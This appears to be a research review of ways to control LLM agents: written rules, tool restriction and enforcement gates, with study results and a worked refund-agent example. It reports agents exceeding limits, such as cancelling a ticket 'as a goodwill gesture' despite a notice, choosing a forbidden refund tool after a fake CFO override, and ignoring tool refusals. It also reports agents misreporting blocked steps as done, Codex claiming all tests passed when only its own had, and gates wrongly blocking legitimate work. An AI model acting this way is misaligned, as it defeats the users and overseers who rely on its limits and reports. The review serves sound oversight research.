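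Some evidence suggests that models can write useful structure. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these harnesses, it outperformed the full-size GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks. A harness designed by people still did better where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed code. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how often a model writing a procedure leaves out a step its user requires.

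Dynamic workflows can also be expensive, since a run may use hundreds of subagents. Anthropic recommends trying one on a small part of the job first, and says in its introduction to the feature that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

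## Experiments that compare the three techniques on the same tasks

Most studies of agent control test one technique at a time, each on different tasks and models, so their results are hard to compare. Three studies each keep the agent and tasks fixed and vary only the control method. Their results conflict on whether writing the whole procedure into the prompt helps, and none of them tests tool restriction by itself.

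### Showing, telling and enforcing

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated a procurement project. A user gives the agent a plan of 10 or 15 steps, such as choosing a vendor and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 messages, the user asks for the steps out of order, cancels one and changes the prerequisites of some others. Some messages are traps, in which the user asks for a step before its prerequisites are complete or mentions a finished step again without ordering a repeat. Once per run, the user does order a repeat, and the agent should comply.

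The agent carries out a step by writing a line that contains the step's code and the request's work-order number, so a program can score the run by exact matching. A run succeeds only if the agent does every permitted step that the user requests exactly once, makes the repeat that the user orders, and does nothing else. The instructions always include the rule that each step happens once. The four versions differ in how the agent's past progress affects it:

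- **Transcript:** the agent has only the conversation.
- **Checklist:** every message comes with an accurate list of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directives:** a separate model call works out which step the user means, and code adds a line telling the agent what follows, for example that the step is already done.
- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same directives, and a gate refuses any step that is finished, blocked or cancelled.

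Only the enforcement version is an enforced workflow. The others work entirely through text that the agent reads. This is how often runs with 10-step plans succeeded, with 128 runs for each figure:

| | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
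| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one run, the agent obtained the insurance certificate early on. A few messages later, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number. This was the same step, and the user hadn't ordered a repeat. With only the transcript, the agent obtained the certificate again. It did the same with the checklist, even though it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist". With the directive, it replied that the work was complete and took no further action. It also took no action in the enforcement version, so the gate didn't have to block anything.

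To find out why the agent ignored an accurate checklist, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from the transcript runs, changing one thing at a time. Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step 21% of the time with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist in the message and 1% with the directive. In most of the repeats, it checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already done.

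The agent seems to have relied mainly on its own earlier receipts. When the researchers deleted the relevant receipt from the transcript, the rate of repeats rose to 79%. An agent that kept its own unverified list of progress also succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 55% for the agent that received the accurate checklist.

Moving the directives from the user's message to the system prompt cut the success rate from 84% to 39%, and from 98% to 66% in the version with enforcement. Enforcement didn't prevent the drop because a gate can only block wrong steps, and the agent still has to take the right one. The 98% therefore depended on both the gate and having the directives in the user's message, and no version used the gate alone.

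The main scoring may also exaggerate the gaps, because it counts a step as done if the agent quotes the step's code while declining to do it. Under a more lenient scoring that allows for this, the four success rates for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the difference between directives and enforcement is no longer significant. The enforcement score is also weak evidence of the agent's own judgment, because a program that blindly attempted every step the user mentioned would have succeeded 99% of the time behind the same gate.

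The gate depends on a correct record and a correct interpretation of each request. When another model reworded the user's messages, the accuracy of the model call that matches requests to steps fell from 100% to just under 98%, or about one wrong match per run. These errors lowered the success rate from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. The transcript and checklist versions, which don't use this matching, showed no significant change.

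Refusals could also mislead the user. With the smaller model, the agent's messages presented 70 of 86 refused steps as completed, because the agent learned of each refusal only at the next message. When the researchers told it immediately, it did this in none of 89 refusals. Without immediate notice, a customer at the shop could read that a refund was on its way after the gate had blocked it.

### An airline's rules, and a question of judgement

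Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on two benchmarks from other researchers. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The airline's policy warns agents that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.

The agent's own model converted the policy into 16 rules that forbid particular changes, and code checked them before every call that would change the database. All versions of the agent also had the full policy in the prompt. Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice in each version:

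| Added to the policy in the prompt | Tasks passed | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 26 |
| The facts that the rules depend on, shown with tool results | 52% | 4 |
| A notice that stops a forbidden call once but lets a repeat through | 49% | 8 |
| A gate that always refuses | 54% | 0 |

The gate's gain of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from 4 to 26. The three additions don't differ reliably from each other in tasks passed, but only the gate stopped every change that broke a rule. In one run with notices, the simulated customer said a colleague had already promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged the notice but cancelled anyway, "as a goodwill gesture".

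*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers a reason why a gate can raise the success rate as well as prevent harm. A wrong change can silently corrupt the database and make the task impossible to complete. If the gate refuses that change, the agent can still complete the task.

The same gate barely helped the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could be chance. This model was weaker on the procurement projects but far better at the airline tasks, and it rarely tried anything the rules forbade. The rules could have caught a violation in 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its mistakes were wrong details, such as the flight or payment method, in changes the policy permitted.

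The result also depended on the quality of the rules. The researchers had corrected two of the rules by comparing them with the benchmark's own solutions. When they had the model convert the policy again without those corrections, the new rules blocked 10 of 49 correct changes, mostly because this draft happened to be stricter about cheap tickets.

PM-Bench covers a case where the gate has to enforce a judgement. It tests prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. An agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps and has to recognise when each of 81 tasks is due, based on an event in a short story, the time, or information it has to look up. A record can list the condition for each task, but the agent still has to recognise when that condition is met.

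The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and tasks done at the wrong time:

| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks a model judges not to be due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

With the smaller model, the judging gate blocked about 22 choices per run, about 17 of them correct. The narrower gate brought the score back to slightly above the transcript's. All these runs repeat the same simulated week, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the number of correct choices blocked is too large to dismiss. At the shop, a gate on the refund amount resembles the airline's rules, while a gate on whether a complaint is "serious" would resemble the judging gate.

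### A guide for the whole procedure

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used all three parts of τ²-bench in *PolicyGuide*. GPT 5.4 first converted each policy into a graph of steps and branches, which the researchers checked by hand. Whenever the customer writes, a separate call to the model, called the verifier, reads the conversation and tool results. It starts from the last saved position in the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and adds a message telling the agent to do it. Code stores the position, but the verifier judges whether a step is complete.

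The gate in this design is advisory. If the agent tries to change the database too early, the harness removes the first such call and has the verifier explain what is missing. It lets later calls through until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeats the call succeeds. The harness also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails. PolicyGuide therefore makes the agent more likely to follow the correct steps but doesn't guarantee it, which puts it closer to well-timed natural-language rules than to an enforced workflow.

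Kang and colleagues compared it with an unguided agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs in which a model checks only the calls that would change the database. The table shows pass^4 (success in all four attempts), with GPT 5.4 as the agent:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Check on single actions | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% | 46.2% |
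| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 61.6% |

Most of the average gain comes from telecom. The retail gain could easily be chance, and so could PolicyGuide's lead over the single-action check on the airline tasks. The researchers attribute the telecom gain to that policy's focus on sequence, since over half of its requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the other policies. If a customer's phone can't get online, the agent has to find the fault, tell the customer which setting to change, wait, and test the connection again. The customer makes the change, so there may be no call by the agent for a gate to check, which is a practical example of Schneider's limit on monitors.

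The study also tested what happens if the agent gets the same graph in its own prompt, with no verifier. These are the pass^4 scores on 40 telecom tasks and 40 retail tasks:

| | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the original policy text | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| Verifier with the graph | 67.5% | 72.5% |

The large gain on the telecom tasks needed both an outside checker and a procedure clear enough for the checker to track the current step. A verifier that had only the policy text did little better than the agent with the graph in its prompt. FlowAgent, which uses hints and refusals, reached 35.0% on the same tasks with a procedure that the researchers derived from the same graph.

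With the graph in the prompt, the agent passed 14 of the 40 retail tasks every time, down from 23 without it. The retail policy is mostly a set of conditions that the agent can check in any order, so the graph probably added a lot of text and very little information. The sample is small, but the result suggests that adding more procedure can make an agent less reliable.

An agent can skip a check and still leave the final database correct, so two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of steps in the telecom tasks and applied them to the transcripts. The unguided agent both finished the task and followed all of the rules in 17.5% of runs, compared with 13.1% with the single-action check and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. In more than a third of the runs where PolicyGuide's agent finished the task, it still broke at least one ordering rule. These numbers matter more than the success rates for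 a shop that has to verify identity first.

PolicyGuide also made customers less likely to succeed by lying about their eligibility. In 20 airline tasks with such customers, the customers got what they wanted in 20.0% of attempts with the unguided agent, 12.5% with the single-action check and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

The verifier added between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each conversation and made simulated conversations take more than five times as long. In the main tests, GPT 5.4 wrote the graphs, served the customers and judged the progress, so nobody knows yet how well graphs from another model would work.

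### A library agent controlled in five ways

Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* covers a much simpler job. A chatbot renews library books. It has to check that the library hasn't recalled the book, look up the user's card number, renew for no more than 30 days, send a confirmation, and keep a positive tone. The developer built five versions and ran each one 100 times in six scenarios, for 3,000 runs in total:

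| Version | All scenarios | User gives the wrong card number | User only asks which books they have | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 15.7% | 0% | 94% | 1,870 |
| Short instructions | 82.5% | 57% | 100% | 2,329 |
| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 99% | 100% | 9,879 |
| Checks at the moment of action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3,346 |
| Fixed graph of steps | 80.8% | 99% | 2% | 3,116 |

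The agent with short instructions usually failed by leaving something out. In 43% of its failed runs it never checked the book's status, and in 40% it omitted the confirmation. The prompt said that recalled books can't be renewed, but the agent didn't always infer that it had to check whether the book had been recalled. A step-by-step procedure makes that inference unnecessary, which probably accounts for most of the improvement to 99.8%.

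The checks at the moment of action are gates like the shop's, written in ordinary code, and a second model that can make the agent rewrite a reply with the wrong tone. A tool restriction, set by a separate policy outside the agent, caps the renewal at 30 days. This scenario could not show whether the cap helps, because the agents with short instructions and those with the written procedure also respected the limit in all 100 runs.

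The difference between 100% and 99.8% is one failed run in 600, so the test doesn't show that the checks were more reliable than the written procedure. Even with no failures in 600 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%. The checks did use fewer input tokens, about a third as many as the written procedure.

The fixed graph scored badly because it had no path for general questions, which were one of the six scenarios. It passed 96.6% of runs in the other five. If only one user in twenty asked a general question and the other scenarios were equally common, the graph would pass about 92% of runs and the short instructions about 80%. The ranking of those two versions therefore depends on the developer's mix of scenarios. Classifying each request first would fix this failure, though Strands Agents points out that some users ask a question and request renewals in the same message.

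This is a vendor's test of its own product on one small task, and the post doesn't name the model. The check printed in the post also has gaps that the six scenarios didn't expose, so a perfect score on them doesn't prove that the gate is correct. It requires a successful status check but accepts one for any book, not just the one the agent is about to renew. It also compares card numbers only if the agent has already looked one up. A refund gate that doesn't remember which order the agent checked has the first of these flaws.

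### Why the studies disagree about written procedures

A written procedure made the library agent almost perfect, but in PolicyGuide, one barely helped on telecom and hurt performance on retail. One likely reason is that the detailed library procedure replaced a short summary that left out necessary steps, whereas the agents in PolicyGuide already had the complete policy, which the graph mostly restated.

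*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this explanation. The researchers simulated a bank's customer service with 97 tasks and five models. One agent had three extra files of written procedure in its prompt, one followed a state machine, and one had neither. In half the conditions, they put the exact policy documents for the task in the prompt. In the other half, the agent had to search for the documents and often got incomplete results.

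Averaged over all conditions, neither the files nor the state machine improved the success rate. But the effect of the files depended on whether the agents had to search for documents. Among tasks that only one of the two agents passed, the agent with the files was the one that passed 42.4% of the time when both had the right documents, and 62.7% of the time when both had to search. A written procedure seems to help when it supplies something the agent lacks. Chance would not easily explain the increase (p = 0.016), but the study ran each task only once per condition and used a single search method.

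Task length probably matters too, because small error rates compound over many steps. Renewing a book takes about four steps, while fixing a telecom fault can take far more. PolicyGuide's score also requires four flawless attempts in a row.

Procedures also differ in form and timing. The library procedure was prose for a model to follow, and it used words such as MUST and SHOULD to mark what was compulsory. The telecom procedure was a graph, which suited a verifier that tracks its position in the graph. Zhang and colleagues found that the same short directive worked far better beside the user's request than in the system prompt, where developers usually put procedures.

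Finally, a written rule can do harm if it conflicts with the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* gave four coding agents a 278-word rule file. One rule required a safeguard against duplicate requests, but another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the task didn't include the safeguard. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex added the safeguard, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It often reported that all tests had passed, which was true only of its own tests.

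The studies agree more about rigid procedures in code, which did worse than more flexible checks. The state machine in the banking test lowered the success rate of four of the five models. It also didn't guarantee the identity check, which ran when the conversation entered the phase for carrying out requests. If the code assigned the conversation to the wrong phase, the agent could change an account without verifying anyone. When Lim and colleagues attached the same condition to the tools that make changes, none of 467 changes came before verification, and the success rate held up. The library's flexible checks also beat its fixed graph.

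### How the model affects each technique

Written instructions work better as models improve, but they still have to state the rule. In the procurement projects, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 runs when the instructions didn't say that each step happens once. When they did, it succeeded in all 32, using only the transcript. Without reasoning, adding the rule raised its successes from 4 to 11.

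Directives depend on the model obeying them, and more capable models also obeyed more often. When a directive told the agent not to carry out a step, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro every time. In the main comparison, enforcement succeeded in 93% to 98% of runs with both Qwen models. It helped the weakest model most, but once Qwen3-235B could reason before each reply, enforcement was not reliably better than directives.

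More recent models can follow a short written rule very consistently. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks, each with a target that the agent couldn't reach within the rules. The agent had access to a tool that would have reached it, but the rules prohibited using it. The agents never used the tool in 840 runs, whether they reasoned a little or a lot. The temptation was often weak, though, because there were only 30 runs in which the agent learned, while it could still benefit, that using the tool would count towards the target.

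More capable models respond less to some kinds of control. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions they couldn't answer from the available material, and compared an instruction in the prompt with a refusal from the search tool. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, the instruction raised the share of these questions that the agents declined from 24.4% to 32.3%, and the refusal raised it to 83.7%. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined 17.3% with the instruction but only 3.2% with the refusal. The agents could disregard the refusal because it was only text and didn't prevent them from answering.

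A gate adds more when a model attempts forbidden actions more often, and a model's size is a poor predictor of how often it does so. The airline rules would have caught something in about 3% of runs by two smaller Qwen models, but in 24% of runs by the much larger Qwen3-235B and by GPT-4.1 mini. PolicyGuide's benefit also varied between models. On the airline tasks, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass^4 from 48% to 68%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 72% to 78%. The simpler check on single actions raised Sonnet's score by the same amount.

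### Tool restriction as a separate arm

None of the three main studies has a version in which the only control is a shorter list of tools. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, does. The experiment gives an agent with one job, such as analytics, 200 requests that call for tools belonging to another job, such as payments. The agent has all the tools for both jobs and no guidance, or all the tools and a written list of the ones it may use, or only the permitted tools. The table shows how often it chose a forbidden tool:

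| Model | No guidance | Written list | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In one request, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool for this request, and it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of requests that claimed special authority. The written list reduced that rate to 22%.

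The zeros follow from the design, as they did with causal gating. The other figures probably overstate the danger, because the experiment forced the model to call a tool every time. In another test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that they couldn't fulfil with their permitted tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, even when the forbidden tools were available and only the written list ruled them out.

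Removing tools also didn't make the weaker models stop when they couldn't fulfill a request. Llama 3.1 8B, given only permitted tools, still called one in 71% of such cases. On 140 ordinary requests, replacing the written list with a shorter set of tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and left Haiku's about the same. All three models are small by current standards, so the violation rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

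*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also set out to compare written rules with a fixed filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Behind the filter, three coding agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rule file and 2 with it), and the filter stopped every attempt. But a scripting error left the filter on in these tests both with and without the file, so the results don't show what the file would have achieved alone. Iyer and Babu study tool restriction in more detail, but they compare ways of choosing tools with each other, not with written rules.

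No study here tests all three techniques separately on the same tasks, and Uppala's doesn't test an enforced workflow at all. The three main studies also use simulated users and too few runs to measure rare violations. A test that matched the shop example would put the shop's policy in the prompt, cap the refund tool at $100 and require the identity check before any refund. It would then remove each control in turn and count both the wrongful refunds and the honest customers the agent turned away.

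## Deciding which technique should carry which rule

Nobody has run that test yet, so a developer has to place each rule by looking at the rule itself. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Can code decide whether an action breaks the rule?
2. Does the answer depend on what the agent did earlier?
3. How much harm does one violation do, and can anyone undo it?
4. How often will there be a good reason for an exception?

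### What the answers favour

A rule that code can't check has to stay in words. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company to turning written rules into code, gives the example of telling an agent to "exercise sound professional judgment". This instruction sets no condition on any particular action, so AWS leaves it to the agent's instructions, testing and training. Some rules only need more precise wording before code can check them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* replaces "when the amount is reasonable" with "when the amount is less than $10,000".

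Code can check many of the rules given to AI agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects, and people reviewed a sample. Only 17% of the rules were purely about reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% required inspecting the contents of files, 29% concerned a single action, and 16% depended on earlier actions, such as running the tests before saving a change. But only about a quarter of the checkable rules contained all the information a check would need. Most of the others relied on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests. Rules for customer service probably require more judgement than these software rules.

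If code can decide whether an action is allowed, a fixed restriction is enough unless the decision depends on earlier steps. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), AWS's policy language Cedar evaluates each request on its own, while AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on the agent's history.

The likely harm shows whether enforcement is worth its cost. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, an outside summary of OpenAI's advice, suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk by its reversibility, access and financial impact. A rough calculation can help too. A gate pays for itself if

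n(pcL − qw) > B.

Here n is the number of runs a year, p the share in which the agent attempts a violation, c the share of those attempts that the gate stops, and L the loss from each violation. The gate also blocks legitimate work in a share q of runs, at a cost of w each time, and costs B a year to maintain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop has 10,000 runs a year, with p = 2%, c = 90%, L = $80, q = 3% and w = $10. The gate then prevents $14,400 in losses and costs $3,000 in blocked work, so it is worth having if maintenance costs less than $11,400 a year. This average is a poor guide if a single violation could ruin the company.

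How a gate should handle exceptions depends on how common and predictable they are. If the developer can list them, the gate can include them. If they are rare but unpredictable, the gate should let a person approve them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes "break-the-glass" rules in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient they don't usually treat. If exceptions are common and need judgement, a strict gate would block too much.

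| Answers | Technique favoured |
|---|---|
| Code can't decide | Natural-language rule, with limits on the tools if a mistake could be serious |
| Code can decide, but a violation does little harm | Natural-language rule |
| Code can decide without the history, and violations are serious | Tool restriction |
| Code needs the history to decide, and violations are serious | Gate |
| Violations are serious, but unpredictable exceptions arise | Gate that a person can open |

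### Eight rules for the refund agent

| Rule | Technique | Reason | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | Natural-language rule | Code can't judge tone, and the shop can apologise | Some customers get a cold email |
| Keep emails under 150 words | Natural-language rule | Code could count the words, but a long email does little harm and some cases need one | The agent sometimes rambles |
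| Use judgement with distressed customers | Natural-language rule, and a tool for passing the case to a colleague | Code can't recognise distress, and every case is different | The agent misses the distress, or believes someone who is faking it |
| Never write to the database | Tool restriction (a read-only login) | The answer is always the same, the damage could be permanent, and the agent has no need to do it | The agent reads data it doesn't need |
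| Refund only late orders | Tool restriction (the refund tool looks up the dates) | The dates don't depend on what the agent did | The tool refuses a refund for a parcel that never arrived, until someone adds that case |
| Verify identity before a refund | Gate | The answer depends on an earlier check, and stolen money is hard to recover | A thief who has the customer's details passes the check |
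| Get a manager's approval above $100 | Gate that a manager can open | The answer depends on an earlier approval, and large refunds are sometimes right | A busy manager approves without reading |
| Email the customer after every refund | Workflow code that sends the email | A gate can block an action but can't make the agent act | The email service is down |

The shop can let the agent use its judgement with distressed customers partly because other rules are enforced in code. If the agent believes a false story, it can be kind and escalate the case, but it can't refund someone who hasn't passed the identity check.

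The two gates need more detail than the shop's written policy contains. In AWS's example of a bank's agent, a transfer requires an identity check on the same account within the previous 15 minutes, and a refund above $500 requires a supervisor's approval of that particular charge within the previous 30 minutes. The shop hasn't decided how long its own approvals last.

The shop also hasn't decided whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or to each customer. If it applies to each refund, the agent could pay a customer $90 for each of five late orders without asking a manager. A running total would prevent this, but AWS's system counts only within one session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller who controls the session's identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. The shop should therefore keep a total for each customer in its payment records.

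### Moving a rule from text to code

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code sorts rules mainly by their form. Anthropic calls an instruction the wrong tool for anything that "absolutely must not happen" and recommends hooks and permissions instead. It also recommends a hook for instructions of the form "every time X, always do Y".

Anthropic's test and the table give the same answers for the database, the two gates and the follow-up email. The test is less helpful for a rule that is absolute but vague. For example, the shop may insist that its agent never be cruel to a bereaved customer, but ordinary code can't detect cruelty. A model-based hook could check for it but would sometimes miss it.

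Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, classifies rules as precise or vague and their enforcement as deterministic or probabilistic. A precise rule should get deterministic enforcement wherever possible, and Baracaldo calls relying on a prompt instead "Pretty Please" enforcement. For a vague rule, such as one against flattering the user, a probabilistic check is the best anyone can do.

In OpenAI's published advice, the technique that carries a rule can change over time. In a February 2026 post also called *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo describes a team whose agents wrote a product of about a million lines of code. The team first puts a rule in documentation, then moves it into code when documentation isn't enough. It enforces boundaries between parts of the program but has few checks that block a change from being merged, because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting does more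 harm. Lopopolo says having so few checks would be irresponsible for a team that produces less.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which a rule starts in a prompt and moves into code once enough counterexamples have made it precise. This suits the shop's rules on wording. For refunds, however, each counterexample might be a payment to a thief, so the shop should start with a crude restriction, such as no refunds above $100, and replace it with a gate once the approvals system works.

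Translating a rule into code can change its meaning. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the sample code permits only amounts below $500. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly check whether a text and its translation always agree, because natural language is ambiguous at every level. AWS's tool returns each piece of code beside the sentence it came from and leaves the document's owner to compare them.

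Moving a rule into code should also help with rule files that keep growing, a problem Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) describes too. Once a gate enforces the identity check, the shop can delete the repeated warnings about it but should keep one sentence stating the requirement.

### How the layers affect each other

Without that sentence, the agent wastes steps. It might promise a customer a $400 refund, call the refund tool, get a refusal and have to take the promise back. Anthropic recommends pairing written guidance with enforcement, and the two have to match. If the shop raises the gate's limit to $150 but leaves $100 in the prompt, the agent will keep sending managers refunds that no longer need their approval.

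A refusal should also state its reason. ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues, enforces rules in the operating system. They tested it on 190 simulated coding runs, 114 of which contained a violation. The agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations when the refusal explained the rule and how to comply, but after only 31.4% when it gave a generic error.

However, the explanations also increased wrongful interference, which Zheng and colleagues counted in 18 of the 76 harmless runs with explanations and in only 1 without them. Nearly all 18 involved rules that were too broad. An agent is probably quicker to abandon legitimate work when a mistaken refusal sounds justified.

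Some systems separate correction from refusal. Strands Agents describes a bank's agent that drafts account summaries and emails them to customers. If a draft contains a full account number, a "steer" check returns an instruction to show only the last four digits. "Deny" checks block the email if it contains passwords or internal system data. As described, the deny checks don't cover account numbers, and the requirement to write a draft first is only in the prompt. An agent that skipped the draft could therefore send the full number. The bank should keep the steer check and add a deny check that blocks any email containing a full account number.

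The layers can also work against each other. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that may not send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. At the shop, an instruction to resolve every complaint in one conversation conflicts with a gate that makes the customer wait for a manager. The agent then has a reason to look for a way round the gate, such as a discount code.

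*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a translator that checks its rules for contradictions. This check wouldn't help if an instruction such as "resolve every complaint" is too vague to become code. The shop should reword it as "resolve the complaint or pass it to a colleague", so the agent always has a permitted way to comply.

### What two imperfect layers leave

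Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent breaks the $100 rule in 5% of runs and a gate stops 90% of those violations. The share of runs in which a violation gets through is then

0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

That is 50 violations instead of 500 in 10,000 runs. But this holds only if the gate stops 90% of the violations this agent attempts.

Suppose the shop meant the limit to cover everything it refunds to one customer in a day, but wrote only "any refund above $100". Both the agent and the programmer who wrote the gate read this as a limit on each refund. If a customer has two late orders, the agent refunds $80 for each without asking a manager, and the gate always allows both.

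Let p be the share of runs with a violation, a the share in which the violation comes from this shared misreading, and c the share of the other violations that the gate stops. The share that gets through is

a + (p − a)(1 − c).

With p = 5%, a = 1% and c = 90%, this is 1% + 4% × 10% = 1.4%, nearly three times the first estimate. A second gate based on the same sentence would barely help. Multiplying the failure rates gives 0.05% for two such gates, but the true rate would be at least 1%, because neither gate stops the misread cases. Tests might not reveal the problem either, since the programmer probably wrote them from the same reading.

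Gates written from text miss some violations. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane detected only 77.2% of violations, partly because the model that translated the rules had made some of them too narrow. Detection rose to 94.7% after the model saw the missed cases and revised its rules once. The revised rules were tested on the same cases, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself. A different model helps with some errors, but it can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Clearer wording addresses the ambiguity itself. AWS tells authors to say what each limit applies to, because "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. The shop could also ask its refund staff, who know what the policy is for, for past cases to test the gate, including some where the customer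 had several late orders.
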